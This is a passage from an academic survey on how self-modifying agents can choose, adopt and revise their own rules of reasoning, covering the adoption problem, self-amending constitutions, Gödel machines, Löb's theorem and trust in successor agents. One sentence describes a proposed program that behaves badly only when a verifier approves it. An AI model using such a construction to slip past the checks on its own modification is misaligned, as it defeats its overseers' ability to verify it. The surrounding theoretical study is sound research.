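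This preserves the usual verdict about Emily's belief, but it does not fully settle which rule she should adopt. Adopting a law of thought is an act, and its consequences include its effects on her other beliefs. If Emily wants only to minimise her total error, she has good reason to adopt a law that makes her disbelieve that the child is there. That does not make the disbelief rational, just as Parfit's man having good reason to take the drug that protects him from the robber does not make his later acts rational. Adopting the law would give Emily no evidence that the child is absent, and she might walk into the child.

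Agents in more realistic cases can often gain the accuracy without the false belief. An agent that would otherwise stop inspecting gauge K might end up with more accurate beliefs about the river if it exaggerated its doubts about K. But it could also leave its credence unchanged and make its inspection law harder to repeal. Emily can't do the equivalent, because the children respond to her credence itself.

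## What an agent needs before it can choose its rules

An agent that compares rules by their expected accuracy is already using rules to make the comparison. If it chose those rules earlier, it used other rules to choose them. Philosophers of logic have argued that an agent must have some rules of inference before it can choose any rules. Economists have raised a similar worry about methods of deciding, and legal theorists about the clauses that govern amendments to a constitution. If any of them is right, an agent cannot choose all of its own constitution.

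### Carroll's tortoise

In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), Lewis Carroll imagines a Tortoise who grants two premises from a proof in Euclid:

- A: things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other
- B: the two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing

The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but does not yet accept the conclusion Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant a further premise C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still does not accept Z. Achilles then needs a premise D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles can keep adding premises forever, because the Tortoise never infers anything from them.

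A belief leads to a conclusion only if the agent does something with it, and at some point the agent has to do this without first adopting another belief about what to do. The Tortoise overlooks this by treating a rule of inference as one more thing to believe.

### The adoption problem

In 1974 Saul Kripke used Carroll's point against W. V. Quine, who held that we can revise logic on empirical grounds, as we revise physics. Kripke objected that accepting a logical principle is different from inferring in accordance with it, and that accepting some principles cannot lead a person to infer in accordance with them. Romina Padró, who now publishes as Birman, named this the adoption problem. In *The adoption problem and the epistemology of logic* she describes adoption as a process in which someone first accepts a basic principle and then, because of that, develops a practice of inferring by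 it.

Kripke's main example is universal instantiation, the rule that leads from "All Fs are G" to "This F is G". *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic* (Fairbank and Hlobil, 2025) adapts his story of a person who cannot make this inference. She believes that all ravens are black and knows that there is a raven in a closed box, but she has no idea what colour the raven is. Someone she trusts tells her that every universal statement implies each of its instances. She believes this too, but still cannot say whether the raven is black. To use the principle, she would have to infer from it that "All ravens are black" implies its instances, which is itself a step from a universal statement to an instance.

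So if she can already instantiate, she doesn't need the principle, and if she can't, it doesn't help. Fairbank and Hlobil present the problem as four claims that cannot all be true:

- An agent rationally adopts a principle only if it could not infer by the principle before and can now do so because it has accepted it.
- To begin inferring by a principle because it has accepted it, the agent must first make an inference that uses the principle as a premise.
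- For some principles, this first inference is an instance of the same principle.
- An agent can rationally adopt any principle of logic.

Suppose instantiation is a principle of the kind the third claim describes. To adopt it, the agent must first infer from it, which requires instantiation. We are assuming the agent lacks instantiation, so there is at least one principle it cannot adopt.

The law about gauge K would raise the same difficulty if it were an ordinary belief. The agent would need instantiation to get from "every report from K is true if K has no fault on record" to a claim about Monday's report. It would then need modus ponens, the rule that leads from P and "if P, then Q" to Q, to conclude from the absence of a recorded fault that the report is true. Applying any general, conditional rule takes both steps, so modus ponens seems as hard to adopt as instantiation.

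### Rules that guide without a further inference

Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, reject the claim that an agent must draw an inference from a rule before following it. If following a rule always took an inference, and inferring always meant following a rule, every inference would need another one before it, and nobody could infer anything. Anyone who thinks agents can adopt rules of inference must hold that inferring can be a way of following a rule, and so should allow that some rules guide an agent directly. For example, a tennis player who decides to come to the net after his first serve and stay back after his second can act on this decision all afternoon without working out each time what it requires.

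Boghossian and Wright also find a gap in the argument even if following a rule does take inference. It shows that someone who follows the rule of instantiation must apply instantiation to the rule itself, but not that she must have been able to do this before she accepted the rule. Accepting it might give her the ability to follow the rule and the ability to apply instantiation to it at the same time.

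They then raise a new problem about understanding. Harry understands "all" well enough to report that all the biscuits on a tray are chocolate fingers, but he does not see that this licenses any conclusion about a particular biscuit. A general statement of the rule will contain "all" or something equivalent. If Harry reads it with his present understanding, it cannot direct him to a practice beyond that understanding. If his understanding already supports the practice, he is only working out what he was already committed to. The statement might still cause him to start instantiating, but its content would not have guided him.

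The same dilemma arises for every logical notion whose rules cannot be stated without using it. Which notions these are depends on the language. One could explain "all" using "not" and "there is", but then the agent would already need to understand those two.

### Inference as a skill

Other philosophers deny that a person must acquire a new way of inferring by accepting a principle alone. According to Fairbank and Hlobil, Devitt and Roberts (2023) treat inference as a practical skill in *Changing Our Logic*. On this view, hearing a principle does not give a person the skill, but a coach may eventually teach it to her by repeatedly telling her what to infer and when.

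Williamson, in *Accepting a Logic, Accepting a Theory*, likewise describes accepting a rule as being disposed to make certain inferences. Exceptions can override the disposition, and evidence can change it. He imagines a child who has noticed the patterns *n*/*n* = 1 and 0/*n* = 0. The child then applies both to 0/0 and gets 1 and 0. At first he keeps both dispositions and stops himself when *n* is 0. Later the restriction becomes a habit, and he is no longer tempted. The child has revised two rules for a good reason, without working out how to apply the new rules from a statement of them. But Williamson adds that the same process could replace correct dispositions with incorrect ones.

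Stating the rule can also help with the training. In *Adopting an Inference Rule*, Nava (2025) gives the example of a chess beginner who has learned in words how the knight moves. With her knight on b3, she recalls the statement, counts two squares up and one to the right, and concludes that the knight can go to c5. After many such exercises, she sees at once where it can go. Nava counts her as using the rule only from this point. Before that, she reached the same results in several steps, using other rules she already had. The statement guides her while she learns, but she doesn't need it afterwards, so the regress does not start.

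Nava identifies six rules that such learning draws on, including instantiation and modus ponens, but argues that none is indispensable. Restricted versions are enough, and no particular restricted version is the minimum needed. For example, an agent might be able to instantiate general claims about sentences but not about birds. With suitable versions of the other rules, it could use the principle to work out that "All ravens are black" implies "This raven is black", conclude that the raven is black, and practise until it made the inference in one step. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) also think the problem affects no significant revision of logic. On their view, anyone who speaks a language and can make basic inferences already has the skills to adopt any formal rule.

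These replies are convincing against the claim that one particular principle must come first, but they do not show that an agent could begin with nothing. The pupil must respond to her coach's corrections, the chess player needs other rules, and the speaker has already learned a language. Harry's difficulty also remains for an agent that can improve its understanding only by reading statements of rules.

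Nava points out that if certain rules were needed to adopt others, an agent that dropped one of them would lose its ability to adopt new rules. On his own account, the agent can safely drop any of the six rules, as long as it keeps enough of a restricted version to go on learning.

### Installing a rule

An agent that edits its own program seems to avoid the adoption problem. If it lacks the rule of instantiation, it can install a module that derives instances from general statements. Doyle's laws of thought work this way, because the agent obeys them automatically, without inferring anything from a statement of the law.

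But installing a rule may not be the same as adopting it. Nava describes Oshi, who never learned to infer Q from "P or Q" and "not P" but gains the ability by taking a pill. Nava denies that Oshi has adopted the rule, even if the pill also shows him a statement of it, because the statement does not guide the change. According to Fairbank and Hlobil, those who press the adoption problem would ask what makes such a change more rational than one caused by a blow to the head.

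The answer depends on why the agent made the change. Three agents might end up with the same module for instantiation:

| How the agent acquires the module | Its reason for the change | Its grasp of the rule beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A memory fault writes the module | None | None |
| It tries the module for a day, makes fewer errors and keeps it | Its record of errors | None needed |
| It works through cases from a statement of the rule until the step becomes direct | The content of the rule | Enough to apply the statement |

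Only the agent in the last row adopts the rule in the strict sense. But the agent that keeps the module because of its record also chose rationally, which is all Doyle's theory requires. Fairbank and Hlobil describe a similar position in the philosophy of logic, on which a change in how someone infers is rational if the decision behind it was rational, however the change comes about.

An agent that judges the module by its record still depends on abilities it did not install. It has to compare two error counts, prefer the smaller one and act on that preference by editing its program. If it knew only that programs with the module generally do better, it would have to apply that generalization to itself, which again requires instantiation. It can avoid that step by trying the module out.

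An agent that does not understand a rule may also be unable to foresee where a module that follows it will go wrong. Williamson accepts that everything is identical with itself but is reluctant to infer that Satan is identical with himself, because he does not believe in devils. He has no formal rule for spotting such exceptions. A module that applied universal instantiation mechanically would draw the conclusion, and the agent would have no reason to expect trouble.

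### Deciding how to decide

Before an agent installs or learns a rule, it must decide to do so. The driver who is considering a rule about his car could compare expected costs, ask a mechanic or flip a coin. He has to choose one of these methods, and there are several ways to make that choice too. If a decision is rational only when the agent has rationally chosen the method behind it, every choice requires an earlier one, and the driver can never rationally decide on the rule.

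In a 1991 essay, *Deciding How to Decide*, the philosopher Holly Smith asked whether there is a genuine regress here. There is none if, like Doyle, we don't require the agent to have chosen its method. A driver who reaches the best decision by comparing costs out of habit has decided rationally, even though he never chose the habit. This reply is sound, but it doesn't much help a driver who is wondering which method to use. He needs some method for answering that question, and he cannot have chosen every method he relies on.

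Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser examined the regress in 1988 as a problem about the cost of optimising. An agent that takes this cost into account faces a larger problem, and solving that problem also has a cost. Suppose, for illustration, that the driver stands to lose 8 by choosing his rule carelessly, and that each level of reflection halves this loss but costs 1.

| Levels of reflection | Expected loss from the choice | Cost of reflection | Total |
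|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 |

The driver should stop after two or three levels, so there is a best place to stop even though the sequence is endless. But he does not have the table, and estimating what another level would gain him means reflecting on his own reflection, which adds a level. In practice he needs a stopping rule that he follows without deciding to, such as never going beyond two levels.

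Barton Lipman, whose earlier work on such hierarchies Doyle cited, published a more ambitious answer in 1991. We can start with the driver's possible acts, then form the set of methods for choosing among them, then the set of methods for choosing among those methods, and so on. Roughly, Lipman showed that under certain conditions this sequence has a fixed point, a set X so rich that every method for choosing from it corresponds to an option already in it. An agent that chooses from X settles both what to do and how to decide, at every level at once.

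The result relies on the assumptions that the successive levels fit together well enough to have a limit, and that the agent has coherent expectations about what its methods would produce, including methods it has never tried. Under these assumptions, we can describe an agent as optimising over the whole hierarchy without contradicting ourselves.

The result does not give the agent a procedure. The fixed point may be far too large to search, and the agent must choose by some process that is not a further choice. The result also does not show that the agent's expectations about its methods are correct. For example, a driver who is certain that coin flips find the best rule can choose optimally by his own expectations and still do badly.

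### An amendment clause that amends itself

A legal constitution usually contains a clause that specifies how to amend it. In 1969 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross asked whether people could use such a clause to amend the clause itself. His example was section 88 of the Danish constitution, but an agent with a law that delays every repeal by a day faces the same question. Suppose that this law lets the agent change any of its laws after giving a day's notice. The agent gives a day's notice and replaces the law with one that requires a week's notice. If the new law gets its authority from the old one, the reasoning must run as follows:

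1. A day's notice is enough to change any law.
2. With a day's notice, the agent has adopted a law under which a day's notice is not enough.
3. Therefore, a day's notice is not enough.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise. Ross held that a valid inference cannot establish the negation of one of its premises, so the old law cannot be the source of the new law's authority. He also doubted that a clause that refers to itself is fully meaningful.

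Ross allowed that countries can change how they amend their constitutions. He supposed that the constitution rests on a further norm outside the text. Under this norm, people must obey the authority set up by the present amendment clause until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor until it names another, and so on. Nobody can use the clause to amend this norm, because the clause depends on it.

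An obvious reply is that the argument leaves out the dates. It is consistent to say that a day's notice was enough until Friday and is not enough from Friday on. Doyle's laws about changes of state work this way, because a change has to comply with the laws in the state that the agent is leaving. The old law governs the move to the state that contains the new law, and the new law governs the moves after that. This removes the contradiction, since the two are never in force together, but Ross could still ask why the new law binds the agent once the law that authorised it has gone.

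In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), Peter Suber denies that legal authority has to pass from rule to rule by valid inference. He argues that law rests on the acceptance of the people who live under it and apply it, so if they accept a clause that has amended itself, the new clause is law. Suber also invented Nomic, a game in which players take turns proposing rule changes. Some rules start out "immutable", but the players can vote unanimously to make any of them mutable and then amend it like the others.

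For an artificial agent, the closest equivalent to accepting a law is having machinery that follows it. The new law binds the agent if its program actually waits a week, and no derivation from the old law could make it wait. Suber's account therefore fits the variable part of a constitution well. In the fixed part, the counterpart to Ross's further norm is the designer's provision that the agent obeys whatever laws of thought its state contains. The agent's laws can change under this provision, but none of them can repeal it, because even a law requiring the agent to ignore its laws would have force only through the provision.

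If the agent can rewrite its whole program, it can change this provision too. It would then rely on whatever carries out the rewriting, such as an operating system or a processor. Ross is right that at any moment something operates without authority from a higher rule, but his argument does not show that it must always be the same thing. Which thing it is depends on how much the agent can change.

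### Voting rules that survive their own vote

A rule for changing rules can also fail because the parts of an agent that use it prefer a different one. Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied this problem for voters in *Choosing How to Choose* (2004). They call a voting rule self-stable if no alternative could win a vote held under the current rule.

Suppose an agent consists of five mental faculties that vote on every change to its laws. A threshold is the number of votes a change needs to pass, and the faculties prefer thresholds of 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. Each faculty likes a threshold less the further the threshold is from its favourite in either direction.

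| Threshold in force | Proposed threshold | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Passes |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | Fails |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | Fails |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | Fails |

If the threshold is 3, the faculties replace it with 4, because the two that prefer 5 join the two that prefer 4 and the change needs only three votes. The threshold of 4 then survives, since neither 3 nor 5 gets the four votes needed to replace it, and thresholds further away would get no more.

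However, a threshold of 5 is also self-stable. Three of the five faculties prefer 4, but they need all five votes to change the threshold, so an agent that starts at 5 will stay there. Self-stability has the same weakness as Doyle's ratified judgement, in that a rule may pass because it makes its own removal difficult.

With other preferences, such as favourite thresholds of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, no threshold is self-stable. Under a threshold of 1, any faculty that wants a higher threshold can impose 2. Under a threshold of 2, the two faculties that prefer 1 have enough votes to restore it. Thresholds of 3, 4 and 5 also fail, because enough faculties want to lower each of them by one.

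Barberà and Jackson also consider constitutions with separate thresholds for ordinary decisions and for changing the voting rule. In the last example, suppose a change to the voting rule needs three votes. An ordinary threshold of 2 is then stable, because only two faculties want a lower one and only two want a higher one. The agent avoids the circularity by not letting the faculties vote on the threshold for rule changes. If they could vote on that threshold too, the agent would need to know how many votes it took to change it.

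### What reasoning cannot do alone

An agent with a good method of choosing and an amendment rule that survives may still be unable to carry out its decision by reasoning. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, formalise the views of the philosopher John Broome, who describes reasoning as a conscious activity in which some of a person's attitudes lead them to form a new one. A reasoning rule in their model consists of a set of premise attitudes and a conclusion. If the agent holds all the premises, it adds the conclusion to its state. A rule never removes an attitude, and it never takes the absence of an attitude as a premise.

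They ask which requirements of rationality an agent can meet in this way, whatever state it starts from. They also want its reasoning to preserve consistency. A set of attitudes is consistent if some fully rational state contains all of them.

| Type of requirement | Example | Can reasoning achieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Closedness: holding certain attitudes requires holding another | Someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z | Yes |
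| Consistency: certain attitudes may not occur together | Nobody believes both *p* and not *p* | No |
| Completeness: at least one of certain attitudes must be present | Someone prefers X to Y, prefers Y to X or is indifferent | Not without endangering consistency, in almost all cases |

The agent can achieve closedness by having one reasoning rule for each requirement. If its attitudes are consistent, some fully rational state contains them all. That state meets the same requirements, so it also contains every conclusion the rules could add. Adding these conclusions therefore cannot make the agent inconsistent. Dietrich and colleagues admit that no realistic agent would store so many rules. An agent could manage with fewer rules if it took more reasoning steps.

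The negative result about consistency follows directly from the model, in which reasoning only adds attitudes. An agent that believes both *p* and not *p* can meet the requirement only by losing a belief. It might conclude that it ought not to believe *p*, but that would add a third belief without removing either of the first two.

Completeness fails for a less obvious reason. Suppose the agent prefers amending its law about K to repealing it, and repealing it to keeping it, but has not compared keeping with amending. A reasoning rule that always produced a preference for keeping over amending would supply the missing comparison, but it would also make the agent's preferences cyclic.

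The general proof uses an agent with no attitudes. To achieve completeness from every starting point, reasoning must give even this agent one of the required attitudes. But a rule that produces an attitude from no attitudes produces it in every state, including states that conflict with it. The proof assumes only that each required attitude conflicts with some consistent state, which is true of almost any attitude.

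The result about consistency matters for an agent that revises its own constitution, because repealing a law removes an attitude. The agent can adopt a law by reasoning in Broome's sense, and it can conclude in the same way that it ought to repeal one. But this conclusion only adds a belief, and the law stays in the agent's state until something other than such reasoning removes it.

Broome relies on automatic processes to keep people from holding contradictory beliefs. Dietrich and colleagues suggest several ways reasoning could help these processes. Reasoning might undermine the agent's grounds for an attitude, so that the attitude disappears by itself, or it might produce a new attitude that displaces the old one.

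In Doyle's theory, accommodation can do this. The designer could forbid any state that contains both a law and the belief that the agent ought to repeal it. When the agent formed the belief, it would have to make some further change to reach a legal state. But it could give up the belief instead of the law, so the designer would also have to determine which of the two the agent gives up.

An agent choosing between equally good rules also needs automatic help. Dietrich and colleagues discuss Buridan's ass, which stands midway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it cannot choose. Broome's solution is that the ass may follow either of two reasoning rules, one leading to an intention to go left and the other to an intention to go right. But nothing in its reasoning stops it from following both, and it could not then use reasoning to drop the second intention. Similarly, an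 agent could adopt two incompatible amendments if it found them equally good.

These limits depend on Broome's narrow conception of reasoning, as Dietrich and colleagues acknowledge. They disappear if reasoning can start from the absence of an attitude and end in the removal of one. Doyle's laws already start from absences, since "A without B gives c" depends on what the agent lacks, but the agent follows these laws automatically. On either conception, an agent that changes its rules needs a mechanism for removing attitudes, and it cannot set up its first such mechanism by the reasoning that Broome describes.

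### What must be fixed, and for how long

An agent needs little at the start, and its constitutive logic can be almost empty. It needs a few inferences that it makes without consulting a stated rule, a method it did not choose for settling on one option, and machinery that turns its decision into a change of state. None of the arguments establishes that these have to be particularly good. A crude agent that tries modules at random and keeps those that reduce its errors has all three.

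An agent may later be able to replace the rules it starts with. It always relies on some rule that it is not choosing at that moment, but this need not always be the same rule, just as a relay team always has someone carrying the baton without one runner carrying it all the way. The crude agent could use its trials to find a better method of comparing modules, then replace the trials with that method. Nothing from its original constitution need survive except what it cannot edit. In Doyle's theory that includes the constitutive logic, but only because he defines it as the fixed part.

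The order of these changes matters, because an agent that drops its last means of comparing rules before it has another cannot choose a replacement. An agent in the empty state, for instance, would have no reason to leave it. An agent that wants to keep revising itself should therefore make sure that each new set of rules still allows further revision.

The rules an agent starts with may go on affecting the result after the agent has replaced them. With the same five faculties, an agent that starts with a threshold of 5 keeps it, while one that starts with 3 can move to 4 and stay there. So two agents can each follow their rules correctly and end with different constitutions, without either constitution containing a mistake that its agent could find by its own standards. An agent cannot rely on guarding against a bad start by first proving that its rules are sound, because a sufficiently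 strong, consistent formal system cannot prove its own soundness.

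## Proof as a ground for changing the rules

An agent that cannot prove all its rules sound may still be able to prove that one particular change would be an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

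### How a Gödel machine works

The machine starts with a program *p*. One part of *p* deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. Another part searches for proofs. The machine tries to maximise a utility function *u*, such as the total reward it can expect during the rest of its life.

The program also contains axioms, which describe:

- how each instruction changes the state of the hardware
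- the reward for each kind of event, and the cost of each computation and action
- what the designer knows about the environment, such as a set of probability distributions that might govern it
- the machine's initial state, including the code of *p*
- the utility function
- the usual principles of arithmetic and probability

A program can contain a full description of itself without an infinite regress, just as a program can print its own code.

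The machine changes itself in four steps:

1. The proof searcher runs small programs that Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. A technique can propose a rewrite and build up a proof by adding axioms, applying rules of inference to earlier lines, or recording an observed part of the machine's state. It has no way to add an invalid line.
2. The technique can ask for a check of the proof's last line. The check succeeds if this line is a "target theorem", which states that at a certain time *t* the utility of switching to the rewrite is higher than the utility of continuing with *p*.
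3. If *t* has not yet passed, the machine waits for it and then runs the rewrite. Otherwise it goes on searching.
4. The rewrite can replace the learning algorithm, the axioms and the proof searcher itself. It cannot alter what the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

The rewrite is working code that the machine installs directly, so the adoption problem does not arise.

The searcher divides its time among the techniques according to a probability assigned to each in advance. If a technique with probability *P* would find a proof in *f* steps, the whole search needs roughly *f*/*P* steps. With ten instructions to choose from, a technique that is 20 instructions long might have a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so finding the proof could take 10²⁰ times as long as running the technique alone. Schmidhuber still calls the search optimal in its order of complexity, because the factor 1/*P* stays the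 same as the problems get harder. An early rewrite might also replace the searcher with a faster one.

### What the optimality theorem covers

The target theorem compares switching now with continuing to search, so the machine does not always take the first improvement it finds. Suppose the present program is worth 100 and the machine has found a rewrite worth 110. If another day of searching uses up 5 in value but will find a rewrite worth 120, continuing is worth 115. The target theorem for the first rewrite is therefore false, even though that rewrite would be better than never changing. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning that it is worth more than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

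This optimality is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the searcher that the designer supplied. It also applies only to rewrites that the machine makes, and there may be none. Schmidhuber accepts that in some environments the machine can never prove a target theorem, and that with limited time and memory it will miss improvements whose proofs are too long. It might then never replace its poor initial algorithm.

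A verifier that always reaches a verdict and never approves a bad program must reject some good ones. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies agents that accept a modification only after verifying it, and derives limits on them from programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions. For instance, someone could propose a program that works out the verifier's verdict on itself and behaves badly only if the verdict is approval. The verifier must reject this program, which then behaves well. The paper avoids the problem by limiting the agent to a finite set of proposals and a bounded evaluation of each.

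The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, and even consistent axioms can be false. If they include the claim that gauge K never fails, the machine may be able to prove that it should delete its inspection routine. Hibbard argues on similar grounds that "logical certainty is an illusion" for such agents, because they must assume prior probabilities for their observations and for the reliability of their memories, so their proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

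### Löb's theorem

It would help if the machine could at least prove that its proofs never lead to false conclusions. Let S be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list, and let Prov(A) be the arithmetical statement that S proves A. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem about such systems:

If S proves Prov(A) → A, then S proves A.

In words, S can prove "if A is provable, then A is true" only if it can also prove A. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. The claim that the hypothesis is true if it is provable seems safe, but S could prove that claim only if it could also prove the hypothesis, which might be false.

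The proof uses Gödel's methods to construct a sentence L in S that is equivalent to "if S proves L, then A". Now suppose that S proves Prov(A) → A.

1. If S proves L, it also proves "if S proves L, then A", because the two are equivalent.
2. If S proves L, it can also prove that it does so, and combining this with the previous step gives a proof of A.
3. So if S proves L, it proves A, and by our supposition A is then true.
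4. This conclusion, "if S proves L, then A", is equivalent to L. S can carry out the reasoning itself, so S proves L.
5. Since S proves L, it also proves A, by the second step.

Suppose a system could prove that everything it proves is true. It could then prove, in particular, that if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Löb's theorem applied to the statement 0 = 1 is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

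The argument depends on little that is peculiar to arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief have the properties the proof relies on. These logics become inconsistent if the agent can form sentences like L, so the paper proposes two weaker ones. Considering only short proofs does not avoid the problem either, because Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

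### Approving a change and approving a successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, identified where this obstructs self-modification. Suppose that an agent M₁ acts only when it has proved in S that the act will achieve its goal G. It is considering whether to build a faster agent, M₂, that uses the same system and follows the same rule. M₁ cannot predict what M₂ will do, since it wants M₂ to find solutions that it has not found itself. For every act *b*, M₁ knows this much:

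If M₂ does *b*, then S proves that *b* will achieve G.

To approve M₂, it needs to know something slightly different:

If M₂ does *b*, then *b* will achieve G.

M₁ would have to infer that a statement is true from the fact that S proves it, for any statement M₂ might prove. Löb's theorem prevents M₁ from doing this in general, so M₁ cannot give M₂ permission to act, even though M₂ reasons exactly as M₁ does, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were looking for "tiling agents", which approve successors very like themselves, so that the pattern repeats like floor tiles.

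M₁ can still approve particular acts and changes. If M₂ proposes *b* and supplies its proof, M₁ can check each line and reach the conclusion itself. M₁ may also be able to prove that a new sorting routine gives the same results as its old one in half the time, because the proof concerns only the two routines. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes this kind of discipline for self-modifying programs. Each modification must carry a proof, so one can prove properties of the whole system even though its code changes as it runs.

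A Gödel machine also searches for proofs about particular rewrites, so Löb's theorem does not stop it from working. But the theorem can still be an obstacle to proving a particular target theorem. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. A faster searcher finds rewrites sooner, which is an advantage only if the rewrites are good, and the machine can establish in advance only that it will have proved them good. Speeding up the part that acts on the environment raises no such difficulty if the later search stays the same, because the future rewrites are then the same whether or not the machine makes the change.

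### Successors that use weaker systems

Agents can avoid the obstacle by building only successors with weaker proof systems. Suppose system S₁ consists of S₀ plus the axiom that everything S₀ proves is true, and that S₂ is formed from S₁ in the same way, and S₃ from S₂. An agent that uses S₃ can trust a successor that uses S₂, which can trust one that uses S₁. The agent that uses S₀ is the last, because the series has no weaker system for its successor. Starting with S₁₀₀ would only postpone this. Each generation may think faster than its predecessor, but it can't prove some of the theorems that its predecessor could.

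Agents that trust their successors' proofs without such a hierarchy may go wrong in another way, which Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must inspect gauge K at some time, but each day it may leave the inspection to the next day's version of itself if it can prove that the inspection will happen. It knows that tomorrow's version will either inspect K or have a proof that a later version will. If it trusts that proof, it can conclude today that the inspection will happen, so it does nothing. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever inspects the gauge.

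### Weaver's use of assertibility

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) begins with a simpler problem. A machine M may perform an act once it has established a statement A. M builds an assistant that uses the same system S and only proves theorems. When the assistant reports a proof of A, M learns that A is provable in S, but M cannot conclude that A is true without checking the proof.

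The designer could let M act whenever it has established either A or Prov(A). This would cover the assistant's report, as well as proofs that M knows exist but that are too long to write out. However, M might prove "A or Prov(A)" without being able to prove either part. If S is sound, A is true in both cases, but the rule still doesn't permit M to act.

Weaver's solution adds an operator □, where □A means that A is assertible, or has a perfect rational justification. His extended system includes the principle A → □A and an axiom that makes its other axioms assertible. Since each step of a proof preserves assertibility, the system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. He then adds a rule that whenever A permits an act, so does □A. M can now act on its assistant's report. It can also act on "A or Prov(A)", because □A follows from either part.

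The system avoids Löb's theorem because it lacks the converse principle, □A → A. With that principle it would be inconsistent, as we can see from a sentence N equivalent to "N is not assertible". If N were true, it would be assertible by the principle A → □A, which contradicts N, so N is false. By the converse principle, N is then not assertible. But N is equivalent to "N is not assertible", so N is also true, which is a contradiction.

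The agent therefore acts on □A without concluding A. Weaver proves that if S is sound, the extended system never proves a false statement of arithmetic to be assertible. Consistency would not be enough. Suppose S is ordinary arithmetic plus the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. This S is consistent, but the extended system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Every statement then becomes assertible, so the agent may do anything. The agent cannot establish that S is sound, so its designer has to choose a sound S.

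Successors that act for themselves are harder to approve. Weaver's simplest suggestion is to let M₂ think but not act, or to restrict which parts of its code the agent may rewrite. For successors that can act, he introduces a series of numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., each smaller by one than the last. M₁ may act if it proves that the act will make G assertible κ₁ times over, written as G with κ₁ boxes in front. M₂ needs only κ₂ boxes, but M₁ knows that M₂ will have proved its conclusion, which adds one box and brings the total to κ₁. M₁ can therefore approve M₂, M₂ can approve M₃ in the same way, and so on without end.

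If these were ordinary whole numbers, the series of agents would have to end. If κ₁ were 100, κ₁₀₁ would be 0 and M₁₀₂ would need a negative number of boxes. So the numbers must be nonstandard, larger than any number one could count to. The axioms about them are consistent if S is, but it is hard to say what an agent has learned when it proves that G is assertible so many times over. The derivation also does not rule out endless procrastination, because it requires only that each successor does something, which could be building the next successor. Weaver notes that two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, which also keep an infinite series of agents from becoming too weak, have a similar nonstandard flavour. He thinks this is probably unavoidable unless one changes the problem.

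### Trust in one's future probabilities

An agent can change the problem by trusting its successors' probabilities instead of their proofs. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them daily as it works out more proofs. The probabilities are like prices in a betting market, and they must be set so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

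Such a reasoner does not expect its later beliefs to differ from its present ones in a predictable direction. For example, if it thinks there are three chances in four that next month it will give A a probability of 0.8, and one chance in four that it will give A a probability of 0, it already gives A a probability of ¾ × 0.8 = 0.6. It also has a property called self-trust. Roughly, for any threshold *q*,

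P_now(A, given that P_later(A) > *q*) ≳ *q*,

where ≳ means that any shortfall disappears in the long run. If the reasoner learned only that its later probability for A will be above 0.9, it would now give A a probability of about 0.9 or more.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the reasoner must have only limited-precision access to its later probabilities. Suppose instead that its access were precise, and that a sentence B is true if and only if the reasoner's later probability for B is below 0.5. If the reasoner learned that this probability will be 0.5 or more, it could infer that B is false, but self-trust would require it to give B a probability of at least 0.5. The theorem avoids this conflict by replacing the sharp threshold with a gradual one.

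An agent can trust its own probabilities without running into Löb's theorem, because this trust does not require it to accept that they never mislead. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that an estimator could plausibly have similar trust in its own heuristic estimates, which an agent can withdraw when it meets a better argument. The paper does not construct such an estimator.

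Self-trust in logical induction is a long-run property, so it guarantees nothing about any particular day, and early probabilities can be almost arbitrary. It also covers only the same reasoner's later beliefs, so an agent that hands its work to a successor with a different design or different goals needs other reasons to trust that successor.

### Successors that maximise expected utility

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for agents that maximise expected utility and have no reason to modify their own later decisions. These agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned its present situation.

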